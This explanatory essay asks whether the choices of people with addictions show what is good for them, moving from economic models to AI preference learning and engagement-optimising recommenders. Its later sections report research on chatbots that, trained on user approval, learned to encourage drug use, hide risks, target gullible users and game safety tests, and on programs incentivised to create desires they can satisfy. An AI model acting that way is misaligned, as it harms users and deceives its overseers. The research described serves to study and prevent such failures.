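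Whether the condition gives up the desire theory depends on what reason requires. Sidgwick says that rational conduct involves equal regard for all the moments of one's life, whenever they occur. If harmony with reason means only this, a desire theorist can probably accept the condition, since it does not require any particular thing to be worth wanting. It would rule out ruining next year for the sake of tonight. But if the drug is harmless, Nora can smoke it without neglecting any other moment of her life, so her craving may still meet the condition.

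On Parfit's reading, Sidgwick assumes that there are good reasons to want some things and not others, and that the things worth wanting may be those on an objective list. This would exclude Nora's craving if nothing about the drug gives her a reason to want it. But then smoking does her no good because the drug is not worth wanting, however much she wants it and however well she knows the facts. A theorist who accepts this can still hold, as in Parfit's composite view, that nothing benefits a person unless she wants it, but not that getting what she wants is enough to benefit her.

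## Do the choices of people with addictions show what is good for them?

We can observe what Nora buys, even though we can't consult her fully informed adviser. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach known as revealed preference. If a woman spends $10 on cigarettes when she could have bought lunch, she reveals that she prefers the cigarettes. Welfare economists go further and treat her as better off with the cigarettes than with the lunch.

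The desire theory seems to support that second step, but a desire theorist may doubt that her choice shows what she wants in the relevant sense. In Gosling's example, a man chose to visit his depressed friend rather than take a walk, although only the walk attracted him. Addiction gives another reason for doubt, because many people who buy a drug also say they want to stop using it.

The consumers in economics textbooks have no such conflict. Bernheim and Rangel explain in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) that these consumers always choose what they want, so they cannot make systematic mistakes if they have good information. An extra option can't make them worse off either.

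### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions usually fit this picture. By "rational" they mean that a person has stable preferences, looks ahead, and maximizes her utility over time. At any moment, her utility depends on how much of the addictive good she consumes (c), how much she consumes of everything else (y), and a stock left by her past use (S):

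u = u(y, c, S)

The stock grows as she uses the drug and decays at a rate δ. In the simplest version:

change in S = c − δS

If a smoker's stock is 10 and a fifth of it decays each year, she keeps it level by smoking 2 units a year. If she smokes 3, the stock rises to about 11.

With a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers her utility but makes further use more valuable to her. Suppose that when she takes up smoking, a day is worth 10 to her without cigarettes and 12 with them. Years later, a day is worth 2 without them and 8 with them. Her life has become worse, but cigarettes now add 6 to the value of a day instead of 2, so she has more reason to smoke.

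She also foresees all this. She adds the future cost of a larger stock to the price in the shop, and Becker and Murphy call the total the full price. She is potentially addicted if smoking more now would lead her to smoke more later, even allowing for the rising full price. Near a steady level of use, this happens when:

(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, a is how much a larger stock raises the value of further use, and b is how much faster the harm mounts as the stock grows. Suppose a is 4, b is 1 and δ is 0.1. If she discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the left side is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and she is potentially addicted. If she discounts it at 2 percent, the left side is 0.88, and she is not.

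A strong addiction can have a tipping point. If a person's accumulated past use is below it, their use dwindles to nothing, and if it is above, their use keeps growing. Becker and Murphy think that a divorce or a war can push someone past this point, so that they remain addicted after the stress has ended.

Some critics objected that Becker and Murphy's theory portrays addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, but that they would be "even more unhappy" if someone stopped them from using the drug. They compare people who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. Both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term losses by enough. Until then, on this view, continuing as they are is the better choice for them. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that,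 under this theory, governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to others.

### What looking ahead does not prove

Many smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was down by 34 percent 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence that smokers respond to future prices was very fragile, so it instead examined monthly cigarette consumption after US states had enacted tax increases but before these took effect. It found that consumption fell during this period. However, Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

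Even a smoker who plans ahead may not choose what is best for her over her whole life. Suppose smoking gives her a benefit of 10 this year and causes a harm of 30 in twenty years. If she discounts the future at 10 percent a year, that harm counts for only about 4 in her decision now, so she smokes. But a summative desire theory gives her later years the same weight as this one, so it implies that smoking leaves her 20 worse off. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that they use a weak concept of rationality, and they ask whether someone who largely neglects the future should count as rational.

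Her purchases also don't show why cigarettes have come to matter more to her. Becker and Murphy assume that a larger stock of past smoking raises the value of smoking from 2 to 6. But she might buy exactly the same number if past smoking had only made her "want" cigarettes three times as much, without making them any better for her.

### Hot and cold choices

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) instead start from the premise that people with addictions often use drugs by mistake. In their model, a person in a cold state considers all her options and their consequences. A cue may put her in a hot state, in which she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. Past use makes her more sensitive to cues, but she knows this and can plan for it.

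Suppose a man who has given up drinking can walk home past his old bar or take a detour. The detour's extra time and effort are a loss of 2 to him. Walking past the bar has a 30 percent chance of tipping him into the hot state, and the drinking that followed would be a loss of 10. The expected loss from walking past the bar is therefore 3, so he takes the detour. On this model, the detour is evidence of what is good for him, but any drinks he ordered in a hot state would not be. The model doesn't treat all use as a mistake, so if he calmly decided to have a glass of champagne at a wedding, that choice would also be evidence of what is good for him.

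Several facts about addiction fit this model better than the textbook one. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures showing that 70 percent of smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41 percent stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 percent abstained for more than three months. People often relapse after they have been through most of the hardship of quitting. Some check themselves into locked clinics because they expect cravings and want to control what they do. Others take disulfiram, which makes them feel ill if they drink. In successful therapies, people learn to avoid cues or turn their attention elsewhere, which changes their choices without giving them new information.

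Becker and Murphy can explain some failed attempts to quit. A rational smoker might try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before finding a method that suits her, so her early failures need not be mistakes. They have more trouble explaining why anyone would pay to lose an option she could simply turn down. They also have trouble explaining why a man Bernheim and Rangel describe rushed out of his house to find heroin while knowing that this was disastrous for him.

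The two theories support different government policies. Bernheim and Rangel argue that taxing a drug can do harm even when people use too much of it. A tax doesn't stop a person in the hot state from buying the drug, and it leaves her with less money for everything else. They prefer policies that make self-control easier without forcing anyone to abstain, such as limits on advertising, which remove some of the cues.

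But the idea of a hot state is a simplification. The opioid users who worked less for a small dose of morphine when they could earn more money instead were weighing the drug against an alternative. If people can do this while craving a drug, there may be no sharp line between choices that show what is good for them and choices that don't. An observer also can't tell from a purchase alone which state the buyer was in.

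### Choosing what one does not expect to like

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished several things economists might mean by "utility". Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, apply the distinction to addiction. Decision utility is the value a person gives an outcome when she chooses, as shown by what she pursues. Experienced utility is how much she likes the outcome when she gets it. Predicted utility is how much she expects to like it, and remembered utility is how much she remembers liking it.

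Revealed preference measures only decision utility. This matters because people can be wrong about what they will like best. A man might choose a concert because he expects it to be worth 8 to him, and then find that it is worth 3. Berridge and Aldridge call such a choice mistaken but not irrational, since he pursued the concert exactly as much as he expected to like it.

Berridge and Aldridge think craving can make people choose one thing even when they correctly expect another to be better for them. Suppose a woman expects a drug to be worth 2 to her and dinner with a friend to be worth 6. She is right about both, but she chooses the drug. Berridge and Aldridge explain such choices by saying that "wanting" can raise only decision utility. They count a choice as irrational when its decision utility exceeds its predicted utility. Bernheim and Rangel give a slightly different explanation.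 They argue that drugs interfere with how a simple forecasting system in the brain learns, and that people may experience this system as gut feelings.

Berridge and Aldridge illustrate their claim with two patients who had electrodes deep in their brains and could switch on the current themselves. One was a young man known as B-19, who in the 1960s pressed his button voraciously and protested when the researchers took it away. Berridge and Aldridge doubt that he enjoyed the stimulation, because the published reports never quote him as saying it felt good. But this is weak evidence, because the same reports describe the electrode as causing "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth".

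The other patient is a better example. She stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. She described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety and became extremely thirsty. But she may have expected each press to feel better than the last, in which case her predictions were wrong too. Berridge and Aldridge admit that the records are too sparse to settle this. The rats that worked harder for sugar only while a cue was present are stronger evidence that "wanting" can exceed what an animal expects to enjoy.

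Research on drugs can also confuse choice with pleasure. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* points out that some researchers use "reward" to mean anything that reinforces a response. The patients' electrodes were certainly rewarding in that sense, but this means only that the patients kept pressing.

An economist who equated welfare with experienced utility would have to say that Freud was worse off for refusing painkillers. Berridge and Aldridge avoid this implication by limiting their account to decisions people make purely for pleasure.

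### How giving in feels

Everyday temptations other than drug cravings also show that similar choices can bring very different amounts of pleasure. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs* (Hofmann, Diel and Seibel, 2018) reviews a 2013 study by Hofmann and other colleagues that used experience sampling, in which people report their desires and feelings during their daily lives. The researchers collected several thousand observations, covering more than a dozen kinds of desire.

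They defined a temptation as a desire that conflicts with an important goal or value. Two people might each eat a slice of cake, but it is a temptation only for the one who is on a diet. If the conflict had no effect on the pleasure of giving in, both should feel equally good afterward. But the dieter might enjoy the cake more because it was forbidden, or feel so guilty that eating it made her feel worse.

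Acting on a desire generally went with a large gain in how people felt, about 0.9 standard deviations, but the gain was only 0.13 for temptations. Hofmann and colleagues call this "spoiled" pleasure, since guilt and regret apparently cancel most of the enjoyment. The result was no different for the kinds of desire that people generally consider addictive.

The study did not assign people at random to give in or resist, so those who gave in may have differed in other ways from those who resisted. It also doesn't show that giving in feels bad, since people still felt slightly better on average. But an economist who knew only that both people ate the cake might conclude that it was equally good for them.

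### Staking money on quitting

If a smoker's purchases are sometimes mistakes that she can foresee, she might pay to prevent them. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested this with 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. A smoker opened the account with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and for six months she could add money but not withdraw it. She then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned her money if she passed and gave it to charity if she failed. Another 603 smokers could choose a card showing the harm smoking does, such as a blackened lung, and the remaining 616 were the control group.

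Only 83 of the 781 smokers (11 percent) signed the contract. On average, account holders ended up staking about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

Smokers could pass the six-month test by abstaining for a few days, so the researchers put more trust in a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what is assumed about people who never took the test. Between 9 and 15 percent of the control group passed. The researchers found little evidence that the picture cards helped anyone quit.

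It isn't clear that staking money explains the whole effect. In the largest part of the trial, 11.5 percent of the smokers offered the contract passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5 percent of the control group, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. But only 49 of the 515 smokers offered the contract there signed it, and nine of those passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, they account for less than 2 of the 3 percentage points. The rest must come from chance or from an effect on people who turned the contract down, a possibility that Giné and colleagues mention. J-PAL, a research center that studies policies against poverty, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the collectors who visited many clients each week.

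The trial shows that some smokers will pay to restrict their own future choices, which standard economic theory does not predict. But signing such a contract can be a mistake, just as buying cigarettes can, and the smokers who signed weren't very good judges of what it would do for them. Before the offer, about three-quarters of them had said they would quit within six months, but 66 percent of those who opened accounts failed. They lost their deposits and, in most cases, presumably went on smoking. The losses were usually small, because those who failed had saved less, and some told the researchers they had at least cut down.

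### Which choice counts?

The main difficulty with using commitment contracts to show that smoking is bad for smokers is that smokers make conflicting choices. A smoker might sign a contract on Monday to quit smoking and then buy cigarettes on Tuesday, and revealed preference gives no reason to trust the first choice over the second. If choices are evidence of what is good for people, the refusals of the 698 people who turned the contract down also count. Some had no wish to quit, and others may have doubted that they could.

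The calmer choice is not always the better one, as with the woman who changed her mind about painkillers during labor. Suppose another woman pays for an app that blocks messages from her friends every evening so that she can keep working. Most evenings she wants to go out with them, and she pays a fee to unlock her phone. Her choices have the same pattern as those of a smoker who signs a contract and then breaks it. But unlocking the phone may be the choice that is good for her, and using the app may be a mistake.

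A choice triggered by a cue is not necessarily wrong. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* presents a general model of how a "hot" self and a "cold" self reach decisions together. One of its examples of a cue is a picture of a starving child, which makes people want to give money. Someone who donates after seeing the picture may be responding to a need she ignored when she was calm.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore need evidence other than choices to support their view that hot choices are mistakes. They appeal to neuroscience and to what people say about their own drug use, including what they say while using. This is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that choices alone can measure welfare. Brain research may show that a cue caused a smoker to buy cigarettes even though she expected little pleasure from them. To conclude that buying them made her worse off, an economist also has to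 assume something about what makes a life go well, such as that a cigarette is good for her only if she enjoys or values it.

To avoid that assumption, a desire theorist could count both of the smoker's choices and weigh them by how much she would pay. Suppose she would pay $11 on Monday to make sure she does not smoke on Tuesday, but on Tuesday evening she would pay $15 for a cigarette. By this measure, she is better off smoking, but if her craving were weaker and she would pay only $5, she would be better off abstaining. The measure favors smoking in the first case only because her craving is stronger, although the cigarette may be no better for her.

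## What goes wrong when a machine learns what people want from what they choose?

Designers of recommender systems and chatbots also have to work out what people want, and they usually have far more data on choices than economists do. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does and estimates a reward function, a set of numbers for how much each outcome is worth to her. A program then pursues the outcomes with the highest numbers. If the person chose something because she craved it, the estimate of its worth to her may be too high, and the program will give her more of it. A program that can influence people may also learn to create cravings, because a strong desire that is easy to satisfy produces a high score.

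### Two readings of the same choices

People sometimes choose the worse option, so designers need to allow for mistakes. They usually assume that a person chooses an option with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the option's value to her and β is her consistency. When β is 0, she chooses at random. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, she chooses it 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 95 percent of the time when β is 3. A program can therefore work backward from her choices to the difference in value:

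R(A) − R(B) = ln(odds of choosing A over B) / β

Suppose that Nora, who craves a drug she no longer enjoys, chooses it over dinner with a friend 90 percent of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so if β is 1, the program infers that the drug is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than dinner. But if the craving adds 3 to the drug's pull and nothing to its value, the true difference is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, and dinner is better for her. Without the craving, she would choose the drug only about 31 percent of the time. Her actual choices are the same as if she had no craving and the drug were worth 2.2 more than dinner.

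*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the usual assumption noisy rationality. The assumption works well when mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel out over many choices. A craving pushes Nora in the same direction every time, so more observations only raise the probability the program assigns to the wrong number.

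However, the figure of 2.2 is wrong only if satisfying the craving does not benefit her. On the simple desire theory, a craving that lasts while she takes the drug counts like any other desire, so the figure may be correct. Anyone who builds such a program must take a side in this philosophical dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

Watching Nora for longer would not show which reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. To infer the person's reward function, the observer also needs what they call a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. Nora's behavior fits either a high value for the drug with a planner that pursues value well, or a low value with a planner distorted by cravings. It fits every other possible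 reward function too, because for each one some planner would turn it into what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. One absurd explanation is that Nora values nothing and just happens to act as she does. Another is that everything she does is the best thing she could have done. A third is that she always picks the option she values least.

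A sensible explanation of a person's choices needs a longer program, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of her social security number, can change how much she will pay for something, and a full account would have to include how large this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite of a sensible explanation. If a person seems to want money and to be fairly good at getting it, the explanation that she wants to be poor and is equally bad at becoming poor is almost as simple.

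The argument is limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal support for their claim that sensible explanations need longer programs. It also concerns an observer who assumes nothing about people except that simpler explanations are more likely. But people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

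Asking Nora what she wants would help, but her answers are also behavior that the observer has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that what people say they value can change with the order of the questions.

Evidence from inside a person's head might help more. In one of their examples, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better cards. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell which by reading her code, but only if they knew what each variable stood for. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with Nora. Even if a scan could separate the learned value of her pipe from kappa, the multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' model, someone would still have to decide that a rise in kappa does not make the drug any better for her.

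### Longer sessions and worse-off users

A person who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips at a party may want the host to refill it or to take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to explain what can go wrong on websites and apps that show people a stream of posts or videos. They model a company that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how much those users watch.

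The model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". A visit to the platform has two phases. In the first, the user is glad to be watching. Each video is worth v to her on average, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video she is still interested with probability q, so she wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos on average.

In the second phase, she has seen enough, but a video may still hook her. With probability p, the last video appeals to system 1 and she moves on to another without thinking. This continues until a video fails to hook her, and then she leaves. On average she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Adding the two phases gives:

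videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She can foresee all this, and she stays away if a visit would leave her worse off. Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1. The company tries out several kinds of content:

| Content | q | p | Videos per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
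| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows look the same to the company because the user watches five videos in both. But one change raises her benefit from 4 to 10, and the other reduces it to 1. If the company can only make its content more moreish, it will maximize viewing at the point where a visit is worth nothing to her. If it goes any further, she will quit. The model explains how a company could see viewing rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

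Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case in which making videos somewhat more tempting leaves users better off, because the more tempting videos are also more valuable. They also show that maximizing viewing can harm people who have no trouble controlling their impulses. For example, a company might replace a short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing less efficiently.

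Their conclusion that users can be worse off depends on which desires count. System 1 also gets something from the extra videos, but Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. A desire theorist who counted impulses would have to add their satisfaction to the total. The model also leaves out much of what happens in addiction. In the model, watching a video today doesn't make tomorrow's videos more tempting, whereas in incentive sensitization, repeated use gives a drug its pull.

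### Can users teach the algorithm?

A user who knows that an algorithm is learning from her could change her behavior to teach it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how hard this would be. In its model, the user decides deliberately whether to engage with each item, but impulse determines how long she engages. The algorithm maximizes the total time she spends.

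One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. If she always accepts the singer, the algorithm will keep playing the singer. To get it to favor calm music, she has to turn the singer down more than half the time. Each time she does, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

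If enough other users prefer the singer, the algorithm will play the singer by default, and whether refusing is worthwhile then depends on how far ahead she looks. Let r(calm) and r(singer) stand for how much each is worth to her. Shirali proves that she will refuse only if she looks ahead by more than this number of recommendations:

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, the threshold is 10/(10 − 8) = 5. If the singer is worth 9, the threshold rises to 10, because she gains less from changing the recommendations. A woman who looks less far ahead than the threshold will always accept the singer, and the algorithm will go on playing what keeps her listening.

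Shirali's remedy is a button whose only function is to show that the listener doesn't want an item. Pressing it has to take a little effort. With the button, she can listen to the singer some of the time and still make her preference clear. Using the figures above, if the effort of pressing it is set at 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5.

The button would help patient people more than impatient ones, which is a drawback because, in Becker and Murphy's theory, people who heavily discount the future are more likely to become addicted. The model also assumes that the user has full control over whether to start. If the sight of a pipe makes Nora light it before she thinks, she has no chance to refuse.

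### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

So far, the person's desires have stayed the same while the program learned about them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider programs that can change what people want. They represent a person's desires, beliefs and emotions as a state that can change over time, partly because of what the program does. The designers then have to decide which state to use to evaluate each moment.

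One obvious method, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to evaluate each moment by what the person wants at that moment and add up the results. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks or viewing over time implicitly use it. It closely resembles Heathwood's version of the desire theory, which adds up satisfactions and counts getting something only if the person wants it at the time.

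In one example, a program can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a program that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him.

The same arithmetic applies to Parfit's daily injections. Suppose a program can make a woman addicted. She would hate this on the first day with a strength of 50, and each day afterward would be worth 10 for the satisfied craving minus 3 for her wish to be cured. By the ninth day, the total is −50 + (8 × 7) = +6. A program that maximized this score would therefore have an incentive to addict her, even though people are unlikely to bring about the case Parfit describes, in which a theory seems to give the wrong verdict.

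Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person can have only two sets of desires and cannot change back. A program that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if its average score afterward is higher than it could get without the change. Making the program shortsighted doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a sensational headline gets a click immediately, and a program that ignores the future will also ignore the trust it loses later.

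Evaluating everything by a person's original desires also causes problems. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. A program that counts only his original desires will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is. If a person already has a craving when the program first learns what she wants, the program will keep trying to satisfy the craving even if she later loses it.

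In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that making a machine uncertain about which desires count may not be enough to make it safe. They consider a machine that can override what a person wants, for instance with drug injections. Suppose it assigns only a 1 percent probability that a desire it creates would count. Leaving the person alone is worth 5. If it gives her a new desire that is extremely easy to satisfy, her life is worth 4.9 by her original desires and 100 by the new one. The expected value of interfering is (0.99 × 4.9) + (0.01 × 100), or about 5.9, more than 5, so the machine interferes. Because the machine can choose which desire to create, it can look for one so easy to satisfy that interfering has the higher expected value, even though the desire is unlikely to count.

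None of this shows that changing people's desires is always bad. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers could fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence seemed desirable. Heathwood's unfamiliar cuisine is a similar case, since the numbers alone are not enough to tell a new favorite food from an addiction.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that a chatbot could learn to encourage harmful desires without anyone intending it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They repeatedly retrained it to get more thumbs up and fewer thumbs down from users played by other language models.

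Some of the simulated users said they felt a strong urge to do something harmful, such as abuse a drug, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation was designed so that those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made these users much more likely to go ahead. The second case is closer to Parfit's, because the users had no settled desire to smoke until the chatbot influenced them.

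In another test, only 2 percent of users responded well to harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of traits such as gullibility, and gave the others normal advice. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with another model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

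The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setup with undecided users was unrealistic. The experiments show what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users would reward it or whether a chatbot can create anything like a craving.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment with real people, provides some evidence on the last question. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to vary how much its replies resembled those of someone seeking a relationship. The warmer versions used humor, claimed to have emotions and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for conversations of five to ten minutes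 every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week over the month, and slightly faster for those using the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also made people more likely to intend to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health.

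Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking". The pattern is suggestive, but much milder than addiction. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and they could be sad to lose the chatbot without craving it. People also still found the warmer versions more engaging at the end. The study therefore suggests that attachment can grow while enjoyment declines a little, but it doesn't show that people came to want a chatbot they did not enjoy.

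The researchers also made the chatbot warmer themselves, so they did not test whether training on approval would make it warmer. But their results suggest that it might, because developers typically train models on ratings of brief conversations, and ratings from a first conversation overestimated how much people would like the warmer versions after a month. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, though they did not establish why.

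### Asking people what they think afterward

One remedy is to ask users whether they are glad of how they spent their time. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users' satisfaction eventually rises with the length of a session if their interest tends to outlast the pull of the content, and eventually falls if the reverse is true. A company could therefore use even a few surveys to find out when it should stop treating viewing time as a sign of benefit.

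A company could also compare how long people wanted to stay with how long they stayed. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted time, because a company could eliminate it by driving all its users away.

Relying on people's later judgments resembles the view that a desire counts only if the person endorses it, and both have trouble when the person's approval comes and goes. A man may rate his cocaine use highly at midnight and poorly the next morning. The designers have to choose when to ask him, and may choose the morning only because they already think the midnight rating is wrong.

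Software adds another difficulty because it can influence the person's judgment. If a program evaluates Bob's conversion by what he thinks afterward, it will convert him even if it looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate replies after reading them, has a similar weakness. A program could persuade a person to give a higher rating, much as Plant raised his rating of his own life just by deciding to.

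### Giving weight to commitments

Designers could instead give extra weight to what users choose in advance, such as the break reminders that some platforms let people add to their feeds. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a reminder interrupts system 1 and gives the user a chance to leave. If she is still interested, the reminder makes little difference. If many people leave as soon as they see one, the content is probably moreish. And if more people turn on reminders as a company increases viewing, the company can infer that the increase is making them worse off.

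This remedy resembles Watson's view that a person's values are what she would affirm in a cool moment, and Parfit's preference for global desires. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where it is hard to apply. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as recovering her health.

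If the assistant always follows the earlier instruction, she can never change her mind, but if it always follows the later one, her commitment is useless. A waiting period might help, because most cravings fade and a considered change of mind usually doesn't. But a craving that returns every day could outlast the waiting period, and some good reasons for changing one's mind are urgent, like those of the woman in labor.

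### Subtracting the craving

A more direct remedy is to estimate how much a craving affects someone's choices and subtract that effect. For Nora, a program could compare days when she sees her pipe with days when she doesn't. Suppose she chooses the drug over dinner 90 percent of the time when she sees the pipe and 31 percent when she doesn't. If β is 1, the drug's advantage is 2.2 with the pipe and −0.8 without it. The difference is 3, the size of the craving in the earlier example.

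The comparison shows that the pipe adds 3 to the drug's pull, but not that the program should subtract the 3. Cues can prompt choices that are not mistakes, such as the donation to a starving child. The program needs a rule for distinguishing influences that reveal what a person wants from those that distort it. Cues are also only one source of bias. If sensitization affected Nora's choices even on days without the pipe, the figure of −0.8 would still be too high.

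This remedy resembles Heathwood's proposal to count only genuine attraction, and it raises the question of whether a craving is a kind of attraction. If the designers subtract everything that doesn't predict pleasure, they are close to hedonism, and the program would undervalue choices like Freud's.

Alternatively, designers could estimate what a person would choose if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. Carroll and colleagues describe this as optimizing a "privileged" reward function, and note that someone still has to decide which reward function is correct. This approach is a version of idealization, so it would leave Nora's craving in place. Even with the right reward function, a program might still change people's desires. If Derek's wish to be a poet were the privileged one, the program would still turn him into someone who hated poetry.

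### Leaving desires as they are

The remaining remedy is to penalize a program for changing what people want. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's desires would have developed if the program had done nothing. One of their proposals allows the program to satisfy people's desires as they arise, but only if those desires develop as they would have without it. This would rule out creating the craving in Parfit's woman.

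This rule resembles the suggestion that a new desire should count as a benefit only if the person wanted it beforehand, and it is too strict for the same reason. Under it, a program could not introduce anyone to a food they would come to love, and a teacher or therapist could do very little. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples the rule permits only doing nothing.

The rule also works badly for people who are already addicted. Nora's craving would probably continue without the program, so a program that helped her lose it would change how her desires develop. The rule would forbid this even if she asked for help. Designers could make an exception for changes that a person requests, but they would then be relying on the person's endorsement again. If Parfit's drug also made the woman glad to have her craving, she might ask for more of the drug.

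Carroll and colleagues propose a weaker rule. A program may change a person's desires if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of desires she could have. This still protects people from unwanted cravings, since the woman's original desires count against the injections. But it also means that any craving can block a change the person wants at other times. Suppose that every morning Nora wants treatment, but while she craves the drug she would rather keep smoking. If her desires during the craving are one of the sets that count, the rule doesn't allow the program to help her quit.
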